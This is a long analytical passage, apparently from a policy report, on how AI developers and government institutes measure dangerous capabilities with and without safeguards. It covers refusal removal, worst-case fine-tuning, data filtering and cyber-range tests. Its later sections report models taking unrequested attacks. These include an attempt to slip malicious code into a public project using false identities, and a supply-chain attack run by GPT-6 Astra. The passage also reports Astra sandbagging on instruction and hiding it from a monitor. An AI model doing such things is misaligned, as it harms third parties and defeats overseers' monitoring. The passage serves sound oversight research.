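The April report allows a closer comparison because Meta used the VCT and a similar test on human pathogens to measure both capability and refusals. Meta AI refused 86.7% of the 63 VCT questions marked for refusal and 94.3% of the 87 marked in the other test, so it answered about eight and five of them respectively. The two results still can't be combined exactly, because Meta measured refusals with free-response questions and capability with multiple-choice ones. But even if every answer were correct, a user who asked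 each marked question once would get correct answers to at most about 13% of the VCT questions and 6% of the others.

Meta also measured how much its system-level safeguards add in the cyber domain. Attackers succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark and 8.2% against Meta AI, which adds those safeguards, so the safeguards stopped few additional attacks. Meta AI also wrongly refused more harmless cyber questions, 17.6% in its slower "Thinking" mode and 30.3% in its default mode, compared with 11.0% for Muse Spark. A reader who saw only the Meta AI figures could credit the added safeguards with protection that came mostly from the model's training.

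In both reports, Meta gives one verdict without safeguards and another with them. It rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" for chemistry and biology without safeguards, and could not rule out the same rating for cybersecurity. With safeguards, it rated both risks "moderate or lower" and released the model. OpenAI never faced this situation under its own paired ratings. Meta's verdict with safeguards is the harder one to check, because it depends partly on monitoring and other measures that Meta does not describe in full. Meta believes that publishing the details would weaken those measures.

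Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench hacking challenges, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor. The new score comes from a helpful-only variant, while Meta's April summary attributes the old one to the model as-is, so some of the increase could come from fewer refusals. The effect is probably small, because the older model already solved 97.7% of the easy challenges and most of the improvement was on harder ones. In a separate test of real software flaws, both models tried to produce an attack on nearly every task.

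Meta promised additional reports if it released versions with a different risk profile. It has published one, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a mode in which several agents work together, and concluded that the mode did not change the model's risk ratings. This is better than publishing one detailed report per model family, because extra agents or tools can change what the same weights can do.

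### xAI: high scores and almost no answers to harmful requests

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has separate sections on harmful requests and "dual-use" capabilities, meaning skills that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. xAI writes: "We remove safeguards when assessing dual-use capabilities." It used the same sentence and structure in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it calls the capability scores "pre-mitigation".

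| Test | Grok 4, through the API | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.20, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentHarm: malicious tasks for an agent with tools | 14% | 8% | 30% |
| VCT | 60% | 54.5% | 54% |
| WMDP-Chem | 83% | 77.5% | 90% |
| Cybench | 43% | 30% | 53% |

Grok 4 had a lot of dangerous knowledge, scoring well above the human experts' 22.1% on the VCT, and it almost never answered openly criminal requests. As a rough judgment, these results support access through an API while the safeguards hold, together with strict security for the weights, under Bowen and colleagues' scheme.

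The two parts of the card can't show what Grok 4 would score on the VCT with its safeguards on. Its 60% score on the VCT can't simply be multiplied by its answer rate of zero on harmful requests, because those requests cover crimes from fraud to child exploitation, while the VCT asks about failed experiments. xAI trained Grok 4 to refuse only requests that show a clear intent to do harm, and a laboratory question may not show any. In Meta's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals varied widely between the two kinds of question. xAI also uses filters for biological weapons requests, but it doesn't report how many VCT questions they would block. The score with safeguards could be anywhere from zero to about 60%.

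Rounding can also hide some answers. A rate of 0.00 means that Grok 4 answered fewer than one in 200 requests. xAI used thousands of requests, and if there were 3,000, the model could have answered up to 14.

A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still carry them out as an agent. Grok 4.20 answered almost no harmful requests in conversation but complied with 30% of the openly malicious tasks in AgentHarm, about twice Grok 4's rate. AgentHarm covers harassment and fraud as well as cybercrime, so readers can't use the 30% figure to estimate how many Cybench challenges the safeguarded model would solve.

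xAI is also vague about which safeguards it removed. Grok 4 had safety training, filters, and a refusal policy in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. xAI mentions no separate variant or further training that would have removed the safety training. Its description of Grok 4.20 is harder still to reconcile with a pre-mitigation test. xAI defines "pre-mitigation" as performance before it implements safeguards, but it also says that its results come from the final deployed model unless it states otherwise. That model has refusal training.

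The difference may be small for multiple-choice tests such as WMDP-Chem, but it could matter more for Cybench, where the model has to carry out a hacking task. xAI doesn't report how often its models refused during the capability tests, or whether it counted refusals as failures.

The version tested can affect a model's score even when the safeguards are off. Grok 4 scored 60% on the VCT through the API but 71% in the consumer product, and xAI doesn't explain the gap. For Grok 4.20, xAI published dual-use scores only for single-agent mode, although the model can also run as several agents working together. If using several agents improves performance, the published scores understate what the model can do.

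xAI gives only a description of one comparison that readers would find useful. It says that putting the refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt "greatly reduces" answers to harmful requests, but it publishes only the rate with safeguards in place. A customer can't tell whether the model would answer 5% or 50% of those requests without the prompt.

Publishing scores lets readers check a company's conclusions. xAI writes that Grok 4.20 does worse than the human baseline on multi-step genetic cloning questions, but its own table gives 67% for the model and 60% for people. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the discrepancy if xAI had published only its written conclusion.

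xAI argues that openness about AI progress can help developers coordinate on safety and governments write sensible laws. It also warns that a high dual-use score shows a greater ability to help develop weapons, not necessarily a higher risk. That is a good reason to publish refusal rates as well, but it would be more persuasive if both sets of results covered the same questions.

### The three companies compared

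The table covers Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's on Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's on Grok 4.20. For Google, "not stated" refers to its main account of the CBRN and cyber tests.

| Question | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version did the company test? | An earlier version for the full CBRN tests and the final one for the main cyber tests; refusal training not stated | Helpful-only variant for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities | Single-agent mode, labelled "pre-mitigation"; which safeguards were absent not stated |
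| Did it count refusals as failures? | Not stated | No, it removed them before scoring | Not stated |
| Did it publish results with safeguards alongside? | No figure beside the CBRN or cyber verdict | Yes, refusal and attack success rates, mostly on different questions | Yes, answer rates for harmful requests, on different questions |
| Did it give numbers or only a verdict? | Numbers for cyber and for multiple-choice science tests; mostly a written verdict for the rest of CBRN | Numbers, with a verdict before and after safeguards | Numbers, with a general verdict on the safeguarded model |

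## Open-weight models: testing for what others can change

After releasing a hosted model, Google, Meta and xAI can still add a filter or close a customer's account. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both options. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it called their documentation a model card instead of a system card, because other people would build the systems around the models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some of those people will need to add their own safeguards.

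A post-mitigation score is least informative for open-weight models, because the developer's filters aren't included with the weights and people who have the weights can train away the refusals. The score applies only to people who use the model without modifying it.

A developer also cannot fully withdraw an open-weight model after finding a problem that testing missed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models, which had more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

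### Llama 3 with and without refusals

In an appendix to their position paper, Bowen and colleagues compared five of Meta's Llama 3 models with their helpful-only versions. They used the multiple-choice chemistry test and the 39 dangerous chemistry requests from their main experiment, along with AdvBench, a general set of harmful requests. Each cell shows the released model's figure, then the helpful-only version's.

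| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refusals, chemistry requests | Refusals, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% → 23% | 74% → 8% | 98% → 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% → 29% | 84% → 3% | 99% → 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% | 99% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% | 85% → 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% | 69% → 5% |

Accuracy hardly changed. We can learn little from the two smallest models, because they scored about as well as guessing and had almost no knowledge to lose. For the other three, the largest change was two points, well within the margin of error of a test with about 400 questions.

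Refusal rates fell in every case, but only one reached zero. The helpful-only Llama 3.3 70B still refused about eight of the 39 chemistry requests, too many to meet OpenAI's standard of negligible refusals for a pre-mitigation test.

The released models' refusal rates would also have been a poor guide to which weights were more dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the AdvBench requests, while Llama 3.3 70B refused only 69%. Once the refusals were gone, the two models differed mainly in their chemistry knowledge.

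The experiment gives weaker evidence on open questions, which are closer to real misuse. The smallest model's accuracy on the 39 requests fell from 15% to 5%, while that of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 15% to 23%. The automated grader also made errors. It scored the released 3B model as answering 18% of the requests correctly, although the model had refused 84% of them. Bowen and colleagues trust these figures less. Their results show that a model keeps its knowledge when it loses its refusals, but not how well it can use that knowledge on longer tasks.

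### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's framework calls for tests that match the access people will have, which for open weights includes further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company did this for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI made a version that almost never refused, then trained further versions to do better at biology or at hacking. This testing goes beyond a pre-mitigation score, which measures what a model can already do.

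The imagined attacker has machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and can collect specialist data. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3. The table gives their results for the gpt-oss version trained on biology.

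| Biology test | Expert baseline | Against the baseline | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 20% | Above | Worse | About equal to all three |
| Tacit knowledge, the kind people usually gain by doing the work | 80% | Below | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
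| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Worse | Clearly better |

The first row shows that a score measured with safeguards in place can badly understate a model's capability. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused the questions, while the modified version beat the experts. On the other three tests, the released model rarely refused, so removing its refusals changed the scores much less.

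SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. The worst-case versions of gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio finished its tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so the claim that those models were also close to gpt-oss depends on OpenAI's own comparisons.

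The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. According to the model card, the version trained on hacking challenges came within three percentage points of o3 on the professional set. That was only slightly better than the model without the extra training, and the difference could be due to chance. In five simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps into an attack, every model scored zero without hints.

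The released gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so its score already measured its capability. Its failures were mostly general, such as mismanaging time or giving up on a promising approach. More attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need about 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

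OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified versions fell short of the High threshold in both areas. OpenAI also judged that releasing gpt-oss would add only slightly to the biological capabilities people could already get from open models, and published the weights.

The second argument relies on an unequal comparison. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for the harmful tasks but only jailbroke the competing models, and did not give them web browsing in its main comparison. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so the comparison was cautious about this release. Comparing new models with existing ones would be less reassuring as a general rule. If every new open model scored four points above the best existing one, and each developer called that increase marginal, the best open model would be 20 points better after five releases, although no developer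 would have reported a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

### An unpublished threshold

METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers, assessed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, though METR counts eight. The changes included adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures and correcting ProtocolQA, because an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI also reported results for a version of the model with its refusals removed but no extra biology training, which helps readers tell whether the model refused a task or lacked the skill to do it.

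METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had registered internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but did not share them or its reasons for them. OpenAI said it makes the decision holistically, also considering threat models and available safeguards.

This matters because o3, the main comparison, was already close to High. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the 108-question ProtocolQA. Much of the verdict therefore depended on that test and on which experts OpenAI chose as the standard. On the tacit-knowledge test, for example, every model beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by pooling their answers. The model card lists both baselines, but not which one would have changed the decision.

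The review was also narrow. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. The threat model excluded better-funded actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes its version. Such a company could unintentionally raise the model's dangerous capabilities, and an attacker could then download that version.

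### From published weights to stolen ones

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can change them, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can. The main differences are how many people hold the weights, how skilled they are and what hardware they need.

Anyone can download an open model, while a thief may have reasons to keep a stolen one private. A group that can break into a frontier developer probably also has the skill to remove a model's refusals. People who download an open model don't need that skill, because one person can remove the refusals and share the modified model with everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

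Hardware is a weak barrier to running gpt-oss. The larger model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. A leading closed model may need far more memory, which would exclude most individuals but not a well-funded state. All these differences affect how many people could misuse a model's weights, but they largely disappear if a thief publishes the weights. They do not change what the model can do, so the pre-mitigation score remains the right starting point.

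The gpt-oss study also suggests how much a thief could add through training. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browsing tool. If closed models behave the same way, a helpful-only score with good tools should come fairly close to a thief's result. This partly supports Meta's decision to leave malicious fine-tuning out of its Muse Spark tests. But gpt-oss had already had extensive training of the same general kind, and OpenAI's specialist data was limited, with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The result may not hold for a different model or an attacker with better data.

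OpenAI's argument about marginal risk does not apply to theft, because it depended on comparable models already being available to everyone. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, so someone who stole a leading model would get a head start of roughly that long.

### What open-weight developers have reported

Wallace and colleagues criticise the usual practice for open releases, which is to estimate possible harm from how often the released model refuses unsafe requests, even though attackers can change that model. They cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. The criticism is slightly unfair to Meta, which also ran a trial with people planning an attack. But Meta's cybersecurity tests of Llama 3 had a similar problem. Meta described some models in these tests as running "without guardrails", yet Bowen and colleagues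 point out that these models still refused requests.

Their survey found that two Chinese developers had reported less as of early 2025. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Alibaba showed that Qwen-2 rarely complied with requests involving crime, fraud, pornography or privacy violations, but this gives little idea of how much the model could help someone build a weapon. DeepSeek's later report on R1 didn't show this either, because DeepSeek tested the model with its refusal training in place.

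DeepSeek's models have since become much more capable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the largest version, at its highest reasoning effort, as the best open model on general world knowledge, and says it matches leading closed models on many reasoning tests. General scores can't establish whether a model is dangerous, but high scores make it more important to test the model without refusals. A more capable open model also raises the baseline against which the next developer can argue that its release adds little.

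OpenAI reused its worst-case estimate for gpt-oss when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. It reasoned that the estimate still applied because it had trained the new models without additional biological or cybersecurity data. This is sensible, since an attacker could already download gpt-oss. But the estimate will become outdated as training methods and tools improve, so a date beside a worst-case score would help readers judge how far to rely on it.

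For an open release, several versions of a model answer different questions:

| Version tested | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Released model | What people get if they change nothing |
| Released weights with refusals removed | What the model already knows and can do |
| The same, with further training on the dangerous subject | What a skilled attacker could add |
| The same, with relevant documents or web search | Whether outside information makes up for missing knowledge |

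The gpt-oss study covers the first three and includes web browsing. It doesn't cover an attacker who puts back the material OpenAI filtered from the training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might produce further gains.

### When the developer filters the training data

An open-weight developer is in the best position if it filtered the training data, because removing a model's refusals can't bring out knowledge the model never learned. The informative result is then the filtered model's score with its refusals removed.

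O'Brien and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this. They first flagged training documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. The other filter kept some flagged documents that a small classifier judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

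On the standard multiple-choice biology questions, a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, when random guessing should give about 25%. To correct for this, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that didn't show the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance level on that version.

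The filtered models also continued to lack the dangerous knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on ordinary text, whereas the safeguards they had added to other models after training quickly failed. This matters because users with no harmful intent may accidentally undo these post-training safeguards while adapting a model to their own work.

Lasting resistance to a determined attacker is harder to establish. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their longest attack was not very large in absolute terms, and that someone who can run a short attack could extend it at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. The research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But once one attacker has assembled it, others could use the same data or the resulting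 model.

Later work has weakened the case for durability. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and argue that the apparent resistance depends heavily on the conditions of the attack and may be slight or absent. *DETER* (2026) cites separate evidence that stronger fine-tuning can substantially reduce the durability that earlier studies reported. These results make it unsafe to assume that a filtered model's score will stay low, though they do not dispute that filtering lowers the score at release. A developer should therefore also publish the score after serious retraining.

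The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging, even for the score at release. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the data is much milder than removing it. But it does show that a developer's statement that it filtered the data is not enough reason to expect a lower capability.

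Developers rarely provide the details needed to tell these cases apart. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had publicly mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier companies use some basic form of filtering.

More precise methods could make filtering easier to adopt. Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents wastes good data. Filtering individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, avoids some of that loss. *DETER* cites work by Rathi and Radford in which this approach suppressed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead confines the unwanted knowledge to a set of weights that the developer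 can later erase. In tests that included removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method handled wrongly labelled documents better than filtering did. A developer using it would need to test the model after erasing those weights, since people would download that version.

Filtering can also make refusal scores look worse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites two studies in which models that had seen less of the unwanted material were harder to train to refuse correctly. A filtered model might therefore refuse dangerous questions less often than an unfiltered one but answer them badly, so someone who saw only the refusal rates could prefer the more dangerous model.

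Filtering may be of little use for cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A developer can't easily remove the knowledge needed to exploit a flaw and still offer a model that is good at finding and repairing flaws. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to beneficial ones.

Filtering has one advantage that applies only to closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Someone who stole the weights would also need the database, or equivalent documents from elsewhere, to get the same help.

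## Government institutes that test with safeguards switched off

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals and then test what it can do. Outsiders need the developer's help to test a closed model without safeguards. Developers now give government institutes some of that help, and in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published several results from models with some of their safeguards off.

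### What an outside tester has to ask for

A tester can ask the developer to turn off the classifiers, provide a helpful-only version of the model, or both. The model may still refuse if only the classifiers are off, and the classifiers can still block a helpful-only model's answers if the tester reaches it through the ordinary service. A full pre-mitigation result therefore requires both changes, except on tests where either the classifiers or the model's refusals make little difference.

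Refusal training may make little difference in hacking exercises. For example, Anthropic found no cyber refusals when it checked transcripts of Mythos 5. Refusals can matter more in biology. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scores 48.4% on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, or 63.5% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. A tester who had turned off only the classifiers couldn't tell where the model's real ability lies between those figures. SecureBio, the non-profit that also tested gpt-oss, got all the versions of Astra it needed: a pre-release version and a helpful-only one, with the classifiers off for capability tests, and two configurations with safeguards.

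In 2024 access varied between companies. Google DeepMind said it let outside testers turn safety filters down or off, while a forum user inferred that the UK institute had only shallow access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The UK and US institutes also tested o1 together before its release. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) cite the institutes' report when they warn that short tests can lead to shallow elicitation. They also argue that testing only the public product is a poor alternative, because its safeguards can hide the most a model can do and request limits can keep testers from collecting enough data.

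By January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had also given AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their classifiers, along with details such as known weaknesses and classifier scores. The purpose was to find flaws in the safeguards, so this doesn't show whether CAISI also measured capabilities with the safeguards off.

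Testers still often have little time. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. It also had limited time with Astra, and did not finish testing how easily people can monitor the model when it works as an agent.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that developers, testers and governments can be clear about what access a tester received. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

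| Level | Access to the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries before release, training snapshots, helpful-only variants, the model's raw reasoning, classifiers the tester can switch on or off | Minor updates and models with low risk |
| 2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the classifiers' responses | Significant jumps in capability |
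| 3 | The model's internal activity, custom training methods, direct access to the classifiers | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the test |

Testers also get more information about the model at higher levels. They have at least 20 business days at levels 1 and 2, in line with the EU's code of practice, and longer at level 3.

Level 1 includes all the access needed for a basic pre-mitigation test, so a developer can't easily dismiss such access as unusual. But it doesn't let a tester estimate what capabilities a thief could add by training a stolen model, the kind of estimate OpenAI made for gpt-oss. That requires the fine-tuning access in level 2, which Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide. They knew of no outside tester who had tried the deepest level of access on a closed model.

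Astra's results suggest that institutes may soon need access to models' internal activity. A model's raw reasoning can help testers tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real lack of ability. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of those made by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that Astra would do the same without being told to. But if a model did, testers who could see its internal activity might have a better chance of noticing.

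Giving testers more access also increases risk. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model for a real attack, and leaked notes on bypassing a classifier would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's machines, giving testers temporary accounts, logging what they do and having them sign nondisclosure agreements. These precautions are ordinary in other industries, although they take staff time.

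### What the models could do

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial systems.

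AISI did not say in that post which safeguards were active. It later said that turning off developers' cyber classifiers is standard in its cyber testing, so the classifiers were probably off. Any refusals would have lowered the score, so the model's ability to take over such a network is not in doubt. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less certain, because one model might have refused more often than the other.

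A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI figures quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. Completing Cooling Tower at all is better evidence of progress.

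Both exercises lacked active defenders, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their safeguards disabled. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI kept the internet off throughout.

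The descriptions of this test don't make clear whether "safeguards" included refusal training. This hardly matters for the two Astra models, since they never failed. Sol's score of zero would be easier to interpret if a refusal rate were reported with it.

The result may exaggerate the danger to a real company. A configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI considers its results a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra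 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could help the models do more.

### What the models did without being asked

In these exercises AISI measured whether a model could complete an attack it had been told to carry out. In July 2026 it unintentionally learned what some models would do without being told to. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, targeting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

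Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers. The setup clearly contributed, since AISI had not told the models how they could use the internet, and a faulty prompt in some runs made the exercise appear unsolvable within its limits. But some models went beyond those limits even when they had the instructions they needed. The models had also kept at least some of their training to behave well, which AISI says is why it had not thought explicit limits necessary.

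AISI then designed a test for this behaviour and ran it on Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so no real system was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

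OpenAI's system card, published almost four weeks earlier, had given lower figures from AISI's testing. It reported the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% and the 29.2% evidently come from different runs or different ways of counting, so neither should be read as a correction of the other.

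It's also unclear how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had worked out that nothing was real, the result would be much less worrying.

Zero Energy better shows what a thief could do with the weights, because a thief would ask for an attack. The 29.2% figure matters more to a company that uses the model for legitimate security work with the classifiers off, because the model might carry out an attack that nobody requested. A helpful-only version would be a poor choice for testing for unrequested attacks, because the training that removes refusals could also change how the model behaves when nobody asks for harm.

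### The missing comparison with safeguards on

None of the published results from these exercises is paired with a result from the same test with the classifiers on. For instance, OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the behaviour seen in the simulated attacks, but readers can't tell how often the safeguards would work.

AISI does report on safeguards, but it measures how long they take to break. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested. The time gives an idea of how much effort an attacker needs, but not how well the model performs once the attacker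 gets through.

A jailbreak can make a model worse at the task, so the two measurements don't combine easily. To account for this when rating jailbreaks of Astra, OpenAI first checks whether an attack gets the model to do something forbidden, then runs ExploitBench with the jailbreak to see how much of its skill the model keeps. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

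AISI could do something similar with Zero Energy cheaply. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so twelve more would cost about $2,000, or less if the classifiers stopped most of them early. However, one set of runs with the classifiers on would only test them against an attacker who makes no effort to hide. AISI would also have to let its jailbreak experts try, which would take much more time.

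OpenAI has published such a comparison for two sets of safeguards. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a working demonstration of a software flaw under its standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the scheme for approved defenders. Neither figure is a pre-mitigation result, because Daybreak Blue still blocks some requests.

After AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model's stricter safeguards reduce the risk of misuse (reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). That is probably true, but readers can't tell from OpenAI's reply how large the reduction is.

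### Who decides what the public learns

Developers decide whether to lower the safeguards for a test. In August 2026, after the July incident and a similar one at the private testing company Irregular, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access. The review is reasonable, because both incidents reached systems outside the tests. But because an institute needs the developer's consent for this access, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

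AISI has still published findings that companies might have preferred to keep quiet. It named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its account of the July runs and admitted its own mistakes. But the public first learned of AISI's findings on Astra from OpenAI's summary in the system card.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI left these outside findings out of its launch announcement. The announcement instead gave OpenAI's own result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Only people who opened the long system card would have learned that AISI had seen Astra go beyond its authorised target in a different test.

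OpenAI keeps its full Safeguards Report internal because parts of it could help attackers. It also withholds the biological attack scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, though it showed them to selected outside experts. Governments can also learn results before the public does. AISI shared the Zero Energy findings with the Prime Minister before publishing them, TRT Haber reports.

### Whether confidential testing is enough

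Publishing pre-mitigation scores may seem unnecessary for developers if institutes can test models without safeguards. Officials can read the full transcripts and may know more than the developer about who is planning attacks. The NCSC could have told companies to close security gaps without revealing how well any model had done. A high public score might also show attackers which model is most worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues, who want institutes to have access to pre-mitigation models, accept that some results should go only to governments.

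When an institute's findings stay confidential, the public can't check the developer's claims. If AISI had not published its findings on Astra, the public would have had only OpenAI's figure of zero for attacks outside the authorised target. People told only that "the government has tested this model" also can't tell whether the institute spent a month on it or less than a week, or whether the version it tested still refused harmful requests.

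The argument for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for scores. Attack transcripts, jailbreaks and the details of biological tests could help someone cause harm. Knowing that a model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs with its safeguards disabled gives defenders a reason to act without showing anyone how to break into a network. The NCSC advised defenders to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

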